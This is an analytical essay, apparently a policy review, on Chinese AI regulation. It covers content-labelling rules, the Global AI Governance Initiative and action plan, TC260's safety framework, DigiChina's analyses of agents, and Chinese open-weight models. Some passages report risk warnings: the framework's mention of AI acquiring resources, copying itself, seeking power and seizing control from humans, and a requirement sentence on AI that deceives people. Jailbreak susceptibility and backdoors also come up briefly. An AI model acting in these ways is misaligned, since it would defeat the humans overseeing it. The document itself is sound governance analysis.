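- If there is neither a label nor a declaration, but the platform detects signs of AI, it says that it suspects the clip is AI-generated (value 3).

In all three cases, the platform adds its own name or code and a number to the metadata, which lets an investigator trace the clip back through both companies.

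A clip will have no label if the user strips the metadata, declares nothing and gets past the platform's detector. The Chinese central government forbids malicious removal of labels, but the platform would have no way of knowing that the user had removed one. Detection is the only remaining safeguard against people who set out to deceive, and neither the rules nor the standard sets a minimum accuracy for it.

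China was already enforcing labelling before the new rules took effect. Webster told Hendrix in August 2025 that the government's annual internet clean-up campaign that year targeted influencers who failed to label AI-made posts. According to OCPL's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, the Chinese system on paper goes further in several respects than the European Union's AI Act or C2PA, a voluntary scheme that American companies including OpenAI and Google use to record where content came from.

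### The Global AI Governance Initiative and the action plan

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. Huang notes in *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance* that this was two weeks before Britain's AI Safety Summit. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the official English text as *Global AI Governance Initiative*. It is a list of suggestions to other countries, with no obligations or deadlines.

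Several of the suggestions could have appeared in a Western document. The ministry says governments should test AI systems according to their level of risk, and developers should make sure that AI "always remains under human control". Other suggestions concern China's dispute with the United States over chips. The ministry says all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, and nobody should form "exclusive groups" or disrupt the supply chain through "unilateral coercive measures". It also wants companies to respect the sovereignty of the countries they sell to, and it supports talks within the United Nations on an international body to govern AI.

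Huang thought that sovereignty was becoming a core principle of China's AI diplomacy. He also noticed that the official English used "security" where earlier statements had used "safety", and suggested that this could be a turn towards more practical concerns. I give that suggestion little weight, since *anquan* can mean either and the translator may have chosen differently.

Premier Li Qiang announced the action plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has 13 points and never mentions the initiative by name. *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025), from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), describes the plan as building on the initiative, and the plan and the initiative clearly overlap on risk levels, traceability and the UN.

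The tone is milder, though. The phrase "unilateral coercive measures" is gone, and the ministry merely asks countries to "reduce and remove technology barriers". General wording about "controllability" replaces the promise of human control. Instead of a future international body, the ministry backs two specific bodies under the UN: a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on its governance. It also proposes a global platform for sharing data.

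Webster spoke to Hendrix just after returning from the conference. He called the plan's language "pretty fluffy" because it committed the Chinese government to nothing specific and no other government had signed it. He saw it as one of a series of foreign ministry initiatives on cybersecurity and data, all of which stress sovereignty and mutual respect. He was puzzled that China wanted AI to be both open-source and controllable without explaining how, and surprised that it now spoke of "multi-stakeholder" governance, which includes companies and researchers, after years of preferring talks between governments only.

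China's permanent seat on the UN Security Council lets it veto the Council's resolutions, but much of the UN's work on AI happens elsewhere. He therefore overstated China's power when he suggested that it likes to work through the UN because the seat gives it an effective veto over anything the UN does.

Beijing followed up at the next Shanghai conference, in July 2026. China's planning agency and other departments issued a plan there for international AI cooperation in eight areas, including data, computing power and open-source development, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

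### The AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260 wrote its *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) to put the 2023 initiative into practice, and provided its own English text. The CAC attached that text to its announcement, and AGORA has a copy. Geopolitechs describes the framework as a "toolbox" rather than hard law.

TC260 separates risks inherent in the technology from risks that come from using it, and gives countermeasures for each. Training data may contain harmful material, or an attacker may have poisoned it, so developers should select data strictly and leave out sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. AI could also help people without expertise build such weapons. To reduce this risk, developers should remove features that are open to abuse and get better at tracing who ends up using their systems.

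TC260 pairs risks with countermeasures, but the match is poor for loss of control. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), the AGORA copy, warns that AI might one day acquire resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try "to seize control from humans". It lists this under ethical risks, with discrimination and disruption of the social order. The countermeasures for that group are filtering data to prevent discrimination and having emergency controls for AI in key sectors such as government and critical infrastructure. Emergency controls might help against a system that had escaped human control, but only in those sectors. The framework's general measures also include registering systems above a threshold of computing and reasoning capacity, but it gives no figure.

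Version 2.0 followed in September 2025, in Chinese and English. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, it adds a third risk category for AI's wider effects on society and the environment, such as lost jobs and energy use. It also grades risks on five levels, from low to "extremely serious", according to where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread. The safety guidelines now cover each stage of a system's life. Geopolitechs says that version 1.0 already had all three categories, but version 1.0's text has only two.

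Version 2.0 does more about loss of control. Its technical measures include kill switches and ways for developers to return to an earlier version of a model, according to Geopolitechs. Six weeks before Version 2.0 came out, Webster told Hendrix that nothing in Chinese regulation seriously considered existential risk from a superintelligence. That was roughly true of the rules companies have to meet. The 2024 requirements had one sentence on AI that deceives people or copies itself, but included no test for it, and the main text of the standard that followed leaves that sentence out.

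## What did DigiChina's 2025 work say about leaders' priorities, AI agents and open models?

In 2025, DigiChina's contributors disagreed about how seriously China's leaders took the risks of AI and how far those leaders wanted to push the technology. In October, DigiChina found that China had no binding rules written specifically for AI agents, which was still mostly true in late 2026. In December, it reported that Chinese open-weight models had overtaken American ones in downloads, though nobody could say with much confidence who was using them.

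### The Politburo study session

The Politburo holds a study session roughly every six weeks. An outside expert lectures, Xi Jinping speaks, and the state news agency, Xinhua, publishes a summary. The session of 25 April 2025 was only the second on AI, after one in October 2018. DigiChina's forum relied on CSET's translation of Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), so the contributors worked from an official summary and had no transcript of what Xi said.

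Xi told the Politburo that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges". In DigiChina's forum, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment called this Xi's most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns so far. Xi also asked for systems for "technology monitoring, early warning for risks, and emergency response", which Singer took as a sign that regulation was imminent.

Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI agreed that the word "unprecedented" was new, and noted that safety got a whole paragraph, where such summaries usually give it a sentence or two. But China's 2021 ethics guidelines for AI and its February 2025 emergency plan had already mentioned similar mechanisms, and Xi named no specific technology or danger. Wagner and Zhou concluded that the speech "amplifies rather than redirects" China's position. The standards bodies already had detailed work plans, so the speech might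 not speed up their work much.

Helen Toner was struck by how little had changed since 2018. Xinhua mentioned the "rapid progress of new generation AI technology", but not language models, agents or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work. The lecturer, Zheng Nanning, specialized in computer vision and pattern recognition, which are older fields. Toner added that Chinese regulators were clearly following generative AI, whatever the leaders said in public.

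Wagner and Zhou's reading has held up best. Xi also called the opportunity "unprecedented" in the same sentence, which makes the phrase sound less like an alarm. Singer was right that more rules would come, but the main policy on agents took another year. An official quoted that part of Xi's speech in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026). The quotation is weak evidence that the session caused the policy, since Chinese officials routinely cite Xi in announcements.

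The contributors disagreed more about how ambitious China's AI goals were. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, stressed Xi's instruction to be "strongly oriented toward applications". She thought China believed it could win its competition with the United States by getting AI into use, without racing toward AGI. Johanna Costigan focused on Xi's wish for AI to "lead a paradigm shift in scientific research". She had found that a March article in the People's Daily used "paradigm shift" in several senses, one of them close to how American AI companies describe leaps in capability. In her view, officials tacitly supported AGI as long as it was economically useful and had basic safety mechanisms.

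Paul Triolo thought the session was about rivalry. He called Xi's goal of mastering "high-end microchips and foundational software" a direct response to American technology controls. Kevin Neville, a writer and researcher, objected to treating China as a special case. He argued that governments everywhere were responding to economic volatility, shifting geopolitical alignments and environmental stress. He read Xi's call to "grasp the initiative" as a sign of mounting pressure, including from American chip controls.

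Loke's reading had the strongest support in the text, since the phrase she relied on is also in the report's headline. The State Council followed it up that August with a target of more than 70% adoption of AI agents, new smart devices and similar applications by 2027. Triolo could have strengthened his case by quoting Xi's aim to "win superiority in the field of AI". The phrase Costigan relied on is about using AI to do science and doesn't specify what kind of AI Xi had in mind, but some later evidence supports her. Science and Technology Daily's *十条举措让智能体更“能干”* (2026) quotes a Beijing city official who wanted to support models that learn continuously and evolve on their own, to keep raising the limits of machine intelligence.

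Toner also expected China to keep courting developing countries while the United States withdrew from international leadership. Xi had called AI a potential "international public good", and three months later China announced its global action plan. Singer thought Xi had borrowed the phrase from a 2024 statement by an international group on AI safety. But Singer quoted the phrase as "global public good", and CSET's wording, "international", matches the statement a little less closely.

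### AI agents

An AI agent carries out tasks for its user, such as booking a trip or writing and running a program. In March 2025 a startup from Wuhan attracted worldwide attention with an agent called Manus, and larger Chinese companies soon released tools for building other agents. DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2025) examined what Chinese developers and officials called these systems and how China regulated them.

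DigiChina sorted the Chinese terms for AI agents into two families. The first uses *dàilǐ* (代理), which means a representative or proxy, or to act for somebody else. The second emphasises the system's independence. Its most common term is *zhìnéngtǐ* (智能体), roughly "intelligent entity". The boundary is loose, since DigiChina puts *zìzhǔ dàilǐ*, "autonomous agent", in the second family although it contains *dàilǐ*. Even the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute that wrote much of the early policy on agents, used terms from both families in a single 2024 report.

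Officials have since settled on *zhìnéngtǐ*, the term used in the May 2026 Implementation Opinions on agents, as the newsletter Sinocism's bilingual text shows. But the word covers more than the English "agent" usually does. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*, report that the "agent" features of two leading chatbots closed on 15 July. Some users complained of losing "long-term companionship", so these agents were apparently customised chatbot characters rather than software that carries out tasks.

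In October 2025, DigiChina found that existing Chinese law covered agents if they counted as, for example, generative AI services or recommendation algorithms. The documents that dealt with agents directly were standards and reports, which were generally non-binding. CAICT was responsible for most of them, including a standard on agents that write software, which it developed with more than 20 companies. DigiChina could not find the full text of this standard. It dates the standard 27 March but elsewhere mentions a CAICT standard on agents dated 27 May, which may be the same one. CAICT also reportedly led work on an International Telecommunication Union recommendation on testing agents, which the UN agency approved that spring.

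The CAC and two other agencies issued the Implementation Opinions on 8 May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). The agencies define agents as systems that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and act autonomously, and list 19 uses to encourage, including factory scheduling and judicial work. Chinese security reviewers had blocked a foreign purchase of Manus just over two weeks earlier, according to the policy summary *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*.

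Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* includes a full English translation of the framework. The agencies that issued the framework want developers to distinguish three kinds of decision: those only the user may make, those the agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make alone. The user must always be able to know what the agent decided and have the final say. The agencies don't specify which decisions belong in each group, so a company can't tell from the text whether its shopping agent may pay without asking.

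Supervision would depend on where people use the agent. An agent that sorts office email would need little more than a self-assessment and some reporting to the authorities. In "sensitive sectors and key industries", regulators would decide which uses to permit and could require filing, testing and recalls. The agencies do not list these sectors, though they support mandatory standards for health care, transport, media and public security. Geopolitechs expects the stricter rules to cover finance, courts and government approvals as well.

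The Opinions set no fines and mostly tell officials what to study, build or encourage. Other measures followed in 2026:

- In June the government issued seven national standards on how agents identify themselves, find one another and use tools. Cao (2026), in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*, compares the identity system to ID cards. Yicai's *智能体互联网从概念走向落地* (2026) gives their number as GB/Z 185-2026, and "GB/Z" marks guidance, which is not mandatory. Xinhua's *工业和信息化部：依托标准牵引智能体技术创新* (2026) quotes a standards official who said that those on auditing agents and on transactions between them were still to come.
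- In July binding rules on AI that imitates a human personality took effect. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) gives emotional dependence as one of the risks behind them. They apply to some of what Chinese companies call agents, and Doubao and Qwen closed their agent features on the day the rules came into force, although Doubao cited only a "product adjustment".
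- Companies signed two voluntary pacts. TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026) covers the first, on personal information, from July. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) covers a broader one from November, led by CAICT, whose 20 founders included Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent.

In October 2026 the Beijing city government was still only promising to "explore" tiered supervision of agents. DigiChina's description of agent governance as a mix of older law and soft guidance was therefore still largely accurate a year later, although there was much more guidance by then.

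Companies started using agents before the rules were in place. Xinhua's *智能体加速落地，“数字员工”走进千行百业* (2026) cites a survey in which the share of Chinese companies using agents rose from 17.3% at the end of 2024 to 40.3% in the first half of 2026. It also cites a KPMG report in which 88% of companies had built agents into their systems but only 24% were getting a return on investment. The 40.3% and 88% figures are so far apart that the surveys must have measured different things.

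### Chinese open-weight models

In DigiChina's December 2025 brief, *Beyond DeepSeek*, Caroline Meinhardt and colleagues measured model adoption mainly with data from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers' models accounted for 17.1% of downloads and American developers' for 15.8%. In September 2025, Alibaba's Qwen passed Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family of language models. That month, 63% of new models adapted from existing ones were based on Chinese models.

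The last figure is the most impressive, because adapting a model takes more effort than downloading it. The lead in downloads was small, and the two countries together accounted for only a third of the total. Downloads are also a poor measure of use. A test system may download the same model hundreds of times, while a company can download a model once and serve millions of customers with it. Meinhardt and colleagues acknowledged that nobody knows the full extent of use, since anyone with enough computing power can run an open model privately.

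The brief ranked quality with Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. On 4 December 2025, 22 releases from five Chinese companies scored higher there than the best American open model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Many of the 22 were versions of the same few models, and the same table shows that only three of them beat OpenAI's model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests. Chinese companies had the highest-scoring open model on both measures, but their lead was much narrower than the number 22 suggests.

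Meinhardt and colleagues were cautious about benchmark results because companies can tune a model to do well on a leaderboard and often report their own scores. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) independently tested leading models, many performed differently than their developers had reported.

The brief also explains why these models spread even where closed ones were better. Chinese developers had limited access to advanced chips, so they favoured "mixture of experts" designs, which use only part of the model for each piece of text. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion at a time, which makes it much cheaper to run than its size suggests. Licences also became looser. Alibaba limited some versions of its 2024 model to research, but let companies use, change and redistribute its 2025 successor.

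The Chinese government helped open models less directly than many people assumed. Its 2017 AI plan promoted open source, and the state had paid for research, engineering education and computing infrastructure, but DeepSeek seems to have received little or no direct state support before it became famous. Meinhardt and colleagues also warned that the government's support might not last, because it could quickly restrict open models after a serious AI accident or a national security threat.

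On safety, they cited CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times more susceptible than comparable American models to jailbreaking, or being tricked into ignoring their restrictions. That finding concerns one company, and the tester belonged to a rival government. They found no verified evidence of deliberate backdoors in advanced AI systems. Privacy depends heavily on who runs the model. A German company that uses DeepSeek's own app may send its data to China, but it can keep the data in Germany by running the same model on its own servers there. Political censorship can persist in either case because developers build some of it in during training, though users have often been able to remove it.

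For this reason, they advised governments to find out how people actually use Chinese models before making policy about them. They also favoured selective cooperation with Chinese researchers on subjects such as AI incident reporting, which can be discussed without revealing sensitive technical knowledge.

A year later, open models were still somewhat behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached the best open model's score. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. A closed model had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so China still led in open models.

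The gap is longer by other measures. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks a model can complete. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity, where the best open model was also Chinese.

### What might lead Beijing to restrict open releases?

In a July 2026 speech in Shanghai, Xi told his audience to "encourage open source and openness" and also called for "security and controllability". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thought the government had not yet decided how to balance the two, and disagreed with some observers who had concluded that China had committed itself to open models. He expected the government to step in only when security risks that it could not reduce in other ways outweighed the economic and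 diplomatic benefits.

He doubted that fear of dissidents would be the trigger. The best models need hardware worth millions of dollars, and anyone who used one to organise a protest would still have to reach people through platforms that the state watches closely. Cyberattacks seemed a more plausible reason, though China was already vulnerable to skilled foreign hackers, and a new model would add to the threat only if it helped attackers who had the expertise, computing power and motive but lacked a good enough tool. A demonstration that AI could help make a biological weapon might also alarm the leadership. Even then, officials could still let companies publish the weights, but tell them to remove dangerous material from the training data or train models to refuse certain requests.

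Webster also pointed out that companies might close their models for ordinary business reasons. Alibaba kept its most powerful Qwen 3.6 model closed, probably to bring customers to its cloud business, before returning to open weights with Qwen 3.8.

Finally, Webster argued that China benefits from being slightly behind the United States. If advanced AI proves dangerous in some unexpected way, the Americans will probably find out first, and Beijing will have time to block similar Chinese releases or require specific fixes. He put the gap at roughly six months, citing the consensus in Silicon Valley.

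Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations raised the most serious objection to the idea that Beijing would respond so selectively. He told Webster that a major incident could well lead officials to stop the most advanced open releases altogether. Webster accepted this and called China's reaction a "known unknown". The brief he co-wrote in December contained much the same warning.

Raschka's figures make the last argument even weaker. Barry's estimate for cybersecurity is close to Webster's six months, but in overall ability Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights. Nobody can recall weights once others have downloaded them. If a danger took three months to show up in an American model, a Chinese model of similar ability could already have been public for a month.
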